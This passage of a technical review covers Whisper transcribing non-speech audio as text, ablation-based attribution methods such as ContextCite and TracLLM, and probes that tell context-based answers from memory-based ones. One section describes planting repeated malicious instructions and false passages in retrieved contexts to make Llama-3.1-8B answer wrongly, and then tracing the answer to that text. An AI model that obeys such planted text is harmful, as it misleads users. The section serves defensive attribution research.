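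Even when the correct transcript is empty, the error rate depends on what counts as an error. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of near-silence, but wrote something, if only a full stop, for all of them. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, counted any text as an error and reported a rate of 99.97% for the same model on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 city sounds. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala counted only text that remained after Whisper's own filter for silence, and reported 76.08% for the same model and sounds.

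Wang and colleagues also tested Conformer-CTC, a recogniser that does not predict each word from the words before it. It produced text for 13.52% of the city sounds. Conformer-CTC and Whisper differ in many other ways, including their training data, but the gap between their rates is consistent with the view that Whisper's decoder relies on language patterns learned in training when the audio provides little information.

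### Signals inside Whisper

The model's confidence in its own output is much less useful for detecting invented text in Whisper than in translation, where it was one of the best low-compute detectors. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) used 3,611 transcripts of company earnings calls, 23.8% of which annotators had marked as containing invented text. They trained a classifier on three values that Whisper already computes: its average log-probability, its estimate that there is no speech, and a measure of repetition. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 23.6%.

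A classifier that used the decoder's internal vectors from throughout the transcription did much better, with an F1 of 65.5% and an AUC of 0.876, and it didn't need a correct transcript as a reference. In a later comparison on separate test recordings, it scored 62.1% and 0.850. Three detectors of different types all missed the same 12% of inventions, almost all of them single inserted words such as "was".

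Confidence fails to reveal invented text partly because Whisper often gives that text a high probability, as Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. A familiar phrase such as "thanks for watching" is easy to predict once it has begun.

Whisper's internal vectors seem to contain information missing from its transcripts. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, collected 400 recordings of speech and 400 without speech, concentrating on sounds that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the decoder's vector at the end of each transcript. In layers 10 to 28, the probes separated the two groups with 100% accuracy.

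The transcripts of the speech and non-speech recordings differed, so a probe that separates the two does not necessarily show that Whisper detects the absence of speech and outputs text anyway. If many of the non-speech recordings produced stock phrases, the probe could have recognised those phrases instead. Recordings of people saying the phrases would help to separate the two explanations.

The encoder also contains relevant signals before the decoder has written anything. Aparin and colleagues used activations from the large-v3 encoder to predict which non-speech recordings would get past Whisper's filter, with an AUC of 0.77. The AUC was 0.80 when they first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses them as many features, only a few of which are active at once.

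Glazer and colleagues tested Whisper on synthetic speech containing an unlikely word in a misleading context, such as "white lice" where one would expect "white rice". Whisper transcribed the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 of 700 sentences, and the researchers traced some of this bias to the encoder. A method that attributes everything from the encoder to the source would therefore count "rice" as coming from the audio, although the model's bias toward likely words helped produce it.

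### Reducing the inventions

Several groups have tried to reduce inventions by changing Whisper's internal processing. Wang and colleagues switched off attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. The decoder has 20 heads per layer, and switching off three of them reduced the rate of inventions on city sounds from 99.97% to 24.10%. The researchers describe these three heads as jointly responsible for over 75% of the inventions, but that figure can't be divided among the heads because their individual effects do not add up. Switching off heads 1 and 11 together worked less well than switching off head 1 alone, and switching off a fourth head along with the best three raised the rate again.

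They then trained only the heads at those three positions in each decoder layer, using non-speech audio paired with empty transcripts. This worked better than switching those heads off and had almost no effect on the transcription of real speech. Training the whole decoder the same way nearly eliminated the invented text, but it also raised the word error rate on speech to 100%.

Aparin and colleagues changed a small number of sparse-autoencoder features in Whisper's encoder, a technique called steering. On a collection of non-speech audio, steering reduced the hallucination rate from 86.88% to 27.33% for Whisper large-v3 and from 72.63% to 14.11% for Whisper small. It also made Chinese transcription much worse, raising the character error rate of large-v3 from 9.29% to 59.92% on one benchmark. The researchers think this is partly because the autoencoder's training included no Chinese speech.

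Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared non-speech recordings for which Whisper produced text with others that it correctly left blank. They found the main directions in which the decoder's vectors differed between the two groups and removed those components during transcription. Across three sizes of Whisper and three sets of sounds, the average rate at which Whisper produced text from non-speech fell from 31.31% to 2.44%. A gated version, which acts only when Whisper already assigns some probability to there being no speech, reduced the rate to 3.74%.

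The table compares results for large-v3 on the city sounds. The word error rates are for clear English speech.

| Method | Text on non-speech, before | After | Word errors, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads off (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% | 24.10% | 2.12% | 3.57% |
| Three heads retrained (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% | 15.51% | 2.12% | 2.19% |
| Steering in two layers (Aparin and colleagues) | 95.98% | 19.88% | 2.11% | 3.70% |
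| Gated removal (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 76.08% | 2.74% | 4.06% | 6.17% |
| Constant removal (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 76.08% | 0.87% | 4.06% | 12.95% |

The starting rates differ because the groups defined errors differently, so the final rates don't give a fair ranking. Constant removal has the lowest rate, but it also made Whisper discard 10.5% of the recordings of clear speech as silence.

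An outside tool can do about as well. Barański and colleagues added noises before and after spoken sentences, then used a separate voice detector to cut out everything but the speech. Detected inventions fell from 21.3% to 0.2%, and the word error rate fell from 104.8% to 8.0%. The word error rate can exceed 100% because every invented word counts as an error. In the comparison by Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, a voice detector left an average of 5.24% for large-v3, against 4.09% for gated removal, and discarded no real speech. But voice detectors make mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite one that correctly rejected only 61% of a set of environmental sounds.

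Zolkepli's experiments show that a model that rarely writes words for non-speech audio may also miss real phrases. A Malay version of Whisper, trained partly on non-speech audio, wrote words for 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9% for Whisper large-v3. But when a synthetic voice spoke one of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, the Malay version recovered it only 41.1% of the time, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. The Malay version had become less likely to write anything, but no better at telling speech from noise.

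Zolkepli therefore trained versions of large-v3 on non-speech audio together with synthetic recordings of the same phrases. Adding the spoken phrases reduced inventions on real voice-free audio in 31 of 33 pairs of otherwise matching training runs, and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips, down from 61.9%, and recovered 82.7% of the phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8% of the real voice-free clips. The original model did so for 99.9% of them, mainly because Zolkepli had collected those clips by searching for that model's failures.

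### Harm from a misreading and harm from nothing

In translation, the harmful word usually had some connection to the source. ALTI+ matched it to a description of a person in 75.6% of toxic sentences. Such a match is weak evidence in a single case, but the examples and the retraining results also suggest that models had often learned a bad translation for a harmless word. An auditor who looked only for words with a low source contribution could miss these cases. When Whisper produces text from non-speech audio, the input contains no words to misread, and the model added the text even if a bark or a long pause triggered it.

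This difference may explain why internal signals look so much better for Whisper. Telling a recording of speech from a recording of traffic is much easier than finding one bad word in an otherwise faithful sentence. On the earnings calls, where invented words were mixed with real speech, the results were weaker, and single words were the hardest to catch.

Neither case gives much reason to think that the models were especially prone to adding harmful content. The phrase Whisper most often invented was "thank you", and the translation models stopped producing most of their insults when researchers removed the mismatched training pairs. The internal detectors do not distinguish harmful additions from harmless ones, because their training labels mark both a polite phrase and a threat as text that should not be there. The word lists can identify an obscenity, but need a comparison with the source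 to show that the model added it.

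## Removing the input and comparing predictions

The most direct way to test whether a prediction depended on the source is to remove the source and run the model again, which is called ablation. This needs only the model's output probabilities, so it avoids having to divide credit inside the network. It also works whether the model has a separate encoder or reads everything as one sequence. The contrastive log-probability that Dale and colleagues tried on translations is ablation's simplest form. Researchers have mostly used ablation on summaries and on answers drawn from documents, where the source is long and knowing which part mattered is often useful.

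### A summariser without its article

Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, studied BART, an encoder-decoder model. They used the original language model and a version that had received further training, or fine-tuning, on news summaries. They let the summariser write a summary, then went through it word by word and compared four sets of next-word probabilities, always with the same prefix:

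- the language model without the article
- the summariser without the article
- the summariser with part of the article
- the summariser with the whole article.

The language model's prediction shows which next word general training makes likely. The summariser's prediction without an article also reflects what it learned from its training summaries.

To compare two sets of probabilities P and Q, Xu and Durrett used the L1 distance, which adds up the differences over the whole vocabulary:

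D(P, Q) = Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance is 0 if the two sets are identical and 2 if they have no possible word in common. If removing the article lowers the probability of one word from 0.99 to 0.01, that word contributes 0.98 to the distance. The words that gain the lost probability contribute at least another 0.98, so the distance is at least 1.96. Xu and Durrett preferred this measure to the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence, which was unstable with such a large vocabulary.

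They then drew a map with one point for each word. The horizontal position is the distance from the full summariser's prediction to that of the language model without the article, and the vertical position is the distance to that of the summariser without the article. The shares below are for XSum, a collection of news articles with very short summaries.

| Region | Horizontal | Vertical | Share of words |
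|---|---|---|---|
| Like a language model | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 17.6% |
| Needs the article | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 69.6% |
| Pretraining data | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 to 2 | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.5 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 2.1% |

The remaining 8% or so fell between the regions. Xu and Durrett set the boundaries by eye, but most points lay in the corners or along the edges, so moving the boundaries slightly would change little. About half of the words in the first region were prepositions or determiners such as "the". Others completed a familiar name, like "Obama" after "Barack".

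The two small regions hint at where in training a prediction came from. In the fine-tuning region, the summariser can predict the word without the article, but the general language model can't. One example is "from" in "letters from African journalists", part of a stock phrase that opens 0.5% of the XSum training summaries. In those summaries, "from" follows "letters" 49% of the time, compared with 3% in CNN/DailyMail, another news collection.

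The pretraining region contains words that, without the article, the language model predicts but the summariser does not. This region was larger for CNN/DailyMail. Given the opening "Gail Scott was desperate to emulate Kylie", the language model gave "Jenner" a probability of 0.99, which seems too high without the article. Xu and Durrett suspected that the model had memorised some of the test material, so they searched for overlap with OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They found it in 4.5% of the CNN/DailyMail test examples, but they couldn't verify that BART had trained on those pages.

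An empty article is also an unnatural input for a summariser. For the same sentence, the summariser without an article gave a probability of 0.99 to the first part of "Minogue". Because it was trained to summarise articles, this confident prediction may reflect the unfamiliar input more than what the model had learned. A word could then fall in the pretraining region only because the empty input distorted the prediction. Xu and Durrett acknowledge that such inputs differ greatly from the training data, although they found that the summariser generally worked well with little or no text.

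### The case of "Sadiq Khan"

One article described a rally for Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. In the summary, David Cameron urged people to vote Conservative in the mayoral election and criticised "Labour's Sadiq Khan". The language model without the article gave "Cameron" a probability of 0.01, and the full summariser gave it 0.99. For "mayoral", the probability rose from 0.01 to 0.56. For "Khan", it was 0.99 in both cases, which puts the word in the language-model region.

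The model relied on the article as well as its memory to name Khan. The article raised the probability of the first fragment of "Sadiq" from 0.01 to 0.97, and once the model had written "Sadiq", that was enough to produce "Khan". An auditor who tested only the surname would miss this indirect dependence, because the prefix already contained "Sadiq" by that point.

Xu and Durrett also looked for the article word that mattered most to each prediction by masking the words one at a time (replacing each with a blank marker). They then showed the summariser either only the highest-ranked word or everything except that word.

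| Predicted word | Top article word | No article | Top word only | Whole article | Top word masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cameron" | "minister" | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| "mayoral" | "100" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| "Sadiq" (first fragment) | "Khan" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| "Khan" | "Jeremy" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The word "minister" alone raises the probability of "Cameron" to 0.90, so it is almost sufficient for the prediction. But it isn't necessary, because the model predicts "Cameron" just as well from the rest of the article. For "Sadiq", the article's "Khan" is important but far from sufficient. Adding and removing text can therefore give opposite impressions of the same word's importance.

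A prediction can also depend on a combination of sentences. In a summary about the cyclist Rachel Atherton, whom the model wrongly called Laura, the summariser had to name the UCI World Cup. The right word had a probability of 0.09 given one sentence and 0.16 given another, but 0.71 given both.

### ContextCite, step by step

Testing every combination of sentences is impossible for a long document, because 98 sentences have about 3 × 10²⁹ possible subsets. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, estimates the effect of each sentence from a small random sample of subsets:

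1. Split the context into d parts, usually sentences.
2. Draw random subsets, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half. The standard number is 32, and more subsets give better scores.
3. Run the model on each shortened context and record the probability p of the original answer. To study one statement within the answer, record the probability of that statement and keep the text before it fixed.
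4. Convert each probability to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, but log-odds have no such limits, so a linear formula suits them better.
5. Fit the formula log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, where vᵢ is 1 if the subset kept sentence i and 0 if it did not.
6. Read each weight wᵢ as the score of sentence i.

With 98 sentences and 32 runs, ordinary regression has too few observations to determine the weights. ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the sum of the absolute weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. This works if only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found is often true. The number of runs needed then grows roughly with k log d, where k is the number of sentences that matter and d is the total number of sentences.

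In their example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Two of those sentences were responsible for most of the answer. The results of the random runs formed four clusters, depending on whether the subset contained both sentences, neither, only the first or only the second. The effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, so the linear formula fitted well.

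Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged the scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the answer's log-probability fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of new random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite consistently matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning or removing one sentence at a time. Both tests measure importance by deletion, so they can't show whether deletion captures everything the model used.

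Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the sentences that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. The middle sentence's score therefore includes the effect of changing the last sentence's meaning. The problem is probably worse for single words, because deleting one often leaves a broken sentence, and ContextCite did predict the effects of deleting words less accurately than those of deleting sentences.

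### Passages that repeat each other

The older and simpler method is leave-one-out, which removes each part of the context in turn and records the fall in the log-probability of the answer. It requires one run for each part and one for the full context. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies this method to the earlier steps of an AI agent's work, averaging over the words of the action being studied.

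Leave-one-out fails when passages repeat each other. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a context that contains both the true release date of a television series and a planted instruction to output that date. Removing either one hardly changes the answer, because the other is enough to produce it, so both get a score near zero.

The Shapley value avoids this by considering every subset R of the other passages:

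φᵢ = Σ [|R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n!] × [v(R and i) − v(R)]

Here n is the number of passages and v(R) is the probability of the answer when the context contains only the passages in R. The formula gives the average change in this probability when passage i is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the passages. An exact calculation needs 2ⁿ runs, so researchers usually sample some of the orders.

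Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.98 if the context contains at least one copy of a fact and 0.02 if it contains none. Each copy then gets these scores:

| Copies of the fact | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Average effect in random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The last column approximates what ContextCite measures, except that ContextCite uses log-odds and penalizes large weights. ContextCite can handle two copies but is unreliable with five, because on average only one random subset in 32 omits all five. In a standard run of 32 subsets, the chance that none omits all five is more than one in three, and the copies would then appear irrelevant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that their linear formula may fail when many sources contain the same information.

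Wang and colleagues tested this situation by planting text that made Llama-3.1-8B give a wrong answer. In one test, they inserted the same malicious instruction five times into a long document from MuSiQue, a question-answering dataset. In another, they added five false passages for each question to a database built for Natural Questions (NQ). Precision in the table is the share of a method's reported passages that contained planted text.

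| Method | MuSiQue: precision | MuSiQue: seconds | NQ: precision | NQ: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Shapley, sampled | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite, 500 subsets | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |

TracLLM narrows the search before it scores individual passages. To find the five most important of 200 passages, it would divide them into eight groups of 25, score each group, keep the best five groups and split each in half. It would repeat the scoring, selection and splitting until each group contained one passage. This takes six rounds and fewer than 60 runs for each random order, compared with 200 for ordinary Shapley sampling. The running times in the table are similar only because Wang and colleagues gave the other methods more samples to make the comparison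 fair.

TracLLM also averages only the largest contributions of each group, for example the top 20%. In the example with five copies, each copy comes first in a fifth of the orders, so this change would raise its score from 0.19 back to 0.96.

Giving the model one passage at a time and checking whether it still produces the wrong answer (last row of the table) was, surprisingly, about as precise as TracLLM and took at most about a hundredth of the time. The test suits this method because each planted text could usually cause the wrong answer by itself. The method would do badly if the answer required two passages, such as "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie". It is still a sensible first check for an auditor who suspects that a single planted text caused an answer.

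Such checks can also show that strange advice came from the input and wasn't invented by the model. Google's AI Overviews once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, and Wang and colleagues trace this to a Reddit joke that the search had placed in the context.

### Reducing the number of runs

Leave-one-out works better when documents contain little repetition, and Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, made it much cheaper. They combined several shortcuts:

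- The software stores its calculations for the text before the deleted part, which doesn't change. This made the process about 1.6 times as fast without any real loss of accuracy.
- It removes whole paragraphs first, then tests single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. In HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require several documents, the effect of removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' separate effects.
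- A smaller model from the same family scores the answer that the large model wrote. The scores of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model. For a model with one billion, the correlation was 0.88.

Together, the shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast. The correlation of 0.97 also suggests that sentences within a HotpotQA paragraph seldom repeat each other. If they did, removing the whole paragraph would have a large effect, while removing each sentence separately would have almost none. This helps explain why leave-one-out appears to work fairly well in some studies but is nearly useless in the tests with planted copies.

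Using a smaller model is riskier for separating the input's contribution from stored knowledge. A small model stores fewer facts, so it may need a passage that the large model does not need. The high correlations were measured on a task where the answers mostly had to come from the documents.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calculates exact Shapley values, but for a much simpler stand-in model. For every word in the context, the method stores a vector representing the words before it. To attribute a word of the answer, it finds the stored vectors most similar to the one for the question and the answer so far, and checks whether the same word came next. Computing exact Shapley values for this nearest-neighbour model takes roughly N² steps for N words, instead of a number that doubles with each extra word.

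TokenShapley never reruns the language model with text removed, so its scores do not directly test whether a prediction depended on that text. Only context words identical to the predicted word can score above zero, so "minister" could never get credit for "Cameron". On one collection, TokenShapley found the passage that people had marked as the origin of a phrase with 92.5% accuracy, against 83.9% for a method that compares the model's internal vectors. But when Xiao and colleagues deleted the sentences that each method had ranked highest, the log-probability of Llama-3's summaries fell less for TokenShapley (1.01) than for ContextCite with 64 runs (1.38).

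AT2, introduced by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learns to predict the results of ablation from attention weights. Averaging these weights over all attention heads gives unreliable scores, but some heads are more informative than others. AT2 gives each head h a coefficient θₕ and scores a source s as

score(s) = Σ θₕ × (attention from the answer to s in head h).

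To learn the coefficients, the researchers ran 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 examples, or 64,000 runs. This is done only once for each language model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run, and the scores are about as good as those from separate ablations for that answer. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. AT2 can also score the sentences of a model's written reasoning, which helps to trace a conclusion back through that reasoning. But because AT2 learns from ablations, it probably has the same difficulty with repeated information.

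In a theoretical result for very long inputs, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates how removing each word would change a model's output. The method treats deletion as gradual. It adjusts the strength of many words slightly, in random combinations, and uses the initial change in the output to estimate the effect of removing each word completely. For an error of about ε, the number of model evaluations grows with √log(1/ε) / ε and doesn't depend on the length of the input. The paper also proves that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor.

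The guarantee requires "stability", meaning the effects of combining more and more dials must shrink quickly enough. Measurements on Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with stability. Each evaluation takes more compute than an ordinary run because it also computes derivatives. The result is still a set of leave-one-out scores, so repeated passages remain a problem.

### Predictions that survive deletion

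The probability of "Khan" was 0.99 with or without the article. The prefix and the weights were therefore enough to produce the name, but the full summariser may still have copied it from "Mr Khan" in the article. Xu and Durrett accept that the full model might be doing something different internally. If a model can reach an answer in two ways, blocking one leaves the answer unchanged, whichever one it was using.

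Changing the source can reveal more than removing it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, gave models questions with retrieved passages and looked for a value, such as a year, that appeared in both the passages and the answer. They replaced that value throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. A model had relied on the passages if it gave the false value, and on memory if it repeated the original. In the cases this test could decide, the smallest model relied on memory least often (1.2%) and Llama-3.1-8B most often (15.7%).

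Abbas and colleagues then tested whether ablation could predict these results. Leave-one-out had an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.67 across six models. Comparing the predictions with and without all the passages did better, averaging 0.79 at the disputed value and 0.67 over the whole sentence. They concluded that even the better signal measures the information stored in the model's weights rather than the information the model used. A model may give "1985" a high probability without any passages and still write "1995" when the passages contain that year. The distinction also matters for Trinh and colleagues, who convert leave-one-out scores into labels for whether the context or the weights supplied the information.

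Substitution also has a weakness, because it creates a conflict that wasn't there when the model first answered. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the false year was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. The model presumably rejected some dates because they were implausible, and it might have relied on the same passages when the dates were right. In about a quarter of its cases, the larger Qwen2.5-14B gave both values and a note that the source seemed to be wrong.

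## Tests in which the knowledge is known to be in the weights

Ablation can't distinguish an irrelevant passage from one whose content is already in the model's weights. Telling them apart requires knowing what the weights contain, and most developers don't publish their training data. Researchers have therefore trained models on a known set of facts, or tested which facts the models could already recall.

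### Teaching a model half of the evidence

Trinh and colleagues used 1,987 multiple-choice questions from the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They fine-tuned three models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B) on one collection of cybersecurity documents and held back another. For each question, they retrieved passages from both collections, had GPT-4o rate their relevance and kept the best three from each. They shuffled the six passages and had GPT-4o add transitions to make them read as one document. The resulting dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, records which passages came from the fine-tuning documents.

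The fine-tuning put knowledge into the weights. Without context, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3 8B's rose from 53.8% to 96.8%.

Trinh and colleagues then scored the passages with ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley, and compared each method's rankings before and after fine-tuning. Rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top places, ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.32 on average, so in the worst cases the rankings agreed little more than they would by chance. Some of the change may be noise or a side effect of fine-tuning in general. A model fine-tuned on unrelated text would have been a useful control.

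The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM fell after fine-tuning, while those from TokenShapley, which doesn't rerun the model, changed only slightly. Trinh and colleagues count the drop as a failure, because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whatever the model has learned. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure support, but a score that measures the model's dependence on the passage should fall once the model no longer needs it.

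The researchers also tested whether the scores could separate the passages in the fine-tuning documents from the others. None of the four methods labels passages this way, so they added rules based on the idea that the weights already cover a relevant passage's content if deleting the passage barely affects the response. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, for example, a passage counted as new information if it had at least a sixth of the total positive score. TokenShapley on Llama 3 did best, with 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. The rules are crude, but better thresholds would not have helped, since the AUC was also close to 0.5.

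### Why deletion cannot separate the passages

Ablation has the same difficulty here as with passages that repeat each other, except that one copy of the fact is in the weights, and deleting passages can't remove it. The model can answer from that copy alone, so passages that state the answer score near zero whether or not the model trained on them.

The test ensured this by using only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without context and the original model got wrong. Trinh and colleagues also say these questions and answers came from the training data, so the model may have learned some answers directly, without needing either kind of passage.

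The test also covers whether information came from training, which ablation doesn't measure. On TyDiQA, a question-answering dataset, ContextCite scored 0.97 out of 1 for predicting how deletions from the input would affect Llama 3's answers. A method can predict these effects very well without showing what the model learned in training.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original could show what the weights added, but outside an experiment, an auditor rarely has a copy of the model that lacks only the knowledge in question.

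Fine-tuning is also an imperfect substitute for pretraining. The researchers trained a small set of added weights on one subject, while pretraining covers many facts across a large, varied collection of text. The original models already scored well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they had learned some of the subject before fine-tuning. The "unseen" passages were left out of fine-tuning, but pretraining may have included the same facts, or even the same documents.

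### Reading the source from activations

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, had much more success with a probe. It reads a model's activations as the model answers and classifies the answer as based on context or on memory.

To train it, they built a dataset called AttriWiki in which only one source was available at a time. They took 20,000 Wikipedia pages and selected up to three names from each passage. They then prompted the model for each name in three formats, without showing it the passage, and counted the name as known if the model produced it in at least one.

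When a model knew a name, GPT-4o mini removed every mention of it from the passage and added a cue such as "The [description] is called", so the model had to complete the sentence from memory. When the model didn't know the name, GPT-4o mini left it in the passage and removed a different one, so the model had to find the answer in the text. This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples each for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

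The main probe was linear and used a weighted average of the activations from all layers. The table gives its results, and any range covers the three models.

| Test | Correct label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New AttriWiki examples, read at the first word of the answer | Either | F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 |
| The same, read at the end of the name | Either | F1 of 0.94 to 0.96 |
| WebQuestions, with no passage | Memory | 95.5% to 99.6% correct |
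| SQuAD, facts the model could not recall | Context | 91.8% to 99.6% correct |
| Known facts with an unrelated passage | Memory | 92% correct |
| The same, but the passage contains the answer's words | Memory | 72.4% correct |
| Passages that contradict memory | Either | F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 |

Classifiers given only the text of the AttriWiki examples reached an F1 of 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording was enough to predict some of the labels but far from all of them.

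The high scores on WebQuestions and SQuAD are weak evidence on their own. WebQuestions had no passages and SQuAD always had one, so a probe that detected only the presence of a passage would have been right every time. But when the passages were unrelated to the questions, the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory, which rules out that explanation.

It is harder to rule out that the probe detects whether the answer repeats words from the input. In AttriWiki, the answer appears in the input of every context example and no memory example. On unrelated passages that happened to contain the answer's words, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 72.4%, and a more complex probe's fell to 54.1%, close to chance. The linear probe therefore seems to detect more than repetition, but repetition does mislead it. Some of these apparent errors could be correct, if the model did take the word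 from the unrelated passage.

The approach also depends on quizzing the model, which works for names, but advice and tone have no single right answer to test for. Brink and colleagues acknowledge that their method works poorly when the answer contains no clear name, and that each model needs its own probe.

### Why the two results are compatible

The two studies set different tasks, so an F1 of 0.96 in one does not contradict a result at chance in the other. The probe gives one label to a whole answer, whereas Trinh and colleagues wanted a label for each of six passages. Even if the probe correctly labels an answer as coming from the context, it does not identify which passage the answer came from.

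When Brink and colleagues built AttriWiki, they excluded facts available from both the model's memory and its input. Trinh and colleagues tested source separation only on questions that the model could answer from memory, and supplied relevant passages as well. AttriWiki's labels also rest on a recall test. A model can pass this test whichever document taught it the fact, so a "memory" label doesn't show which training document the fact came from.

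Brink and colleagues tried the probe on SQuAD questions that the model could answer from either source. It classified 87.1% of the answers as based on context. They conclude that models usually default to the context when either source is enough, but for these questions they had no independent labels to check the probe against. The recall test can't provide them, because it shows only that the model could have answered from memory.

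Some evidence suggests that models often don't use knowledge they can recall. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, found that models suppress stored knowledge when given a context, even an irrelevant one. This fits the 87.1% figure but doesn't confirm the label of any particular answer.

### When context and memory disagree

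When the input contradicts what a model learned, the model's answer shows which of the two it used, as in the substitution test by Abbas and colleagues. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) uses the same logic to label training examples for a probe, giving a model a statement that contradicts what it learned and then asking about the same fact.

Brink and colleagues object that this confuses where an answer came from with how a model handles contradictions. On such prompts, their own probe scored 0.77 to 0.81 without training on any conflicts, while the earlier conflict-trained probe scored 0.64 to 0.76. But on questions about companies and their products, which AttriWiki hardly covers, the earlier probe scored higher for Qwen2.5, at 0.76 against 0.63.

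How often models follow a false statement depends heavily on the set-up. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites one study in which models kept to their memory about 47% of the time and another in which they followed the context about 96% of the time. The paper proposes that studies distinguish three situations: the model simply receives a contradicting document, it receives the document after giving its own answer, or the instructions specify which source to use.

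Jeripity Venkata tested five models with 9,970 calls. The first two situations used about 450 questions and the third used 100. The last three columns show how often each model adopted the document's false answer.

| Model | Correct with no document | Document alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
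| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When told to use only the document, all five models followed the document essentially every time. The instruction to use their own knowledge included a warning that the document might contain errors, which may account for part of its effect. On other tasks, instructions don't always determine which source a model uses. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models did worse when a passage contradicted their memory, even on tasks where they were supposed to rely on the passage alone.

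After giving their own answers, models adopted the document's false answer less often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. Llama adopted it for 53.8% of the well-known facts and 84.6% of the obscure ones. But the first column shows that the models often had no correct answer to begin with. A model that hasn't learned who directed a film will probably accept whatever name the document gives, and this isn't a preference for context over memory.

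Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, checked for this problem in 31 models. Some of the smaller models almost never gave a book's correct author when the prompt named a different one, but they couldn't name the author without the false statement either. The results also depended heavily on wording. For Qwen3-14B, the share of memorised answers differed by 95 percentage points between a prompt that asked a question and one that began a sentence with "Of course". A conflict test therefore measures how a model behaves with a particular prompt, and may not reveal a stable preference.

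### Where the preference comes from

Researchers who train a model from scratch know exactly what it has seen. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small models on the birth dates, birthplaces, universities and fields of study of 50,000 invented people.

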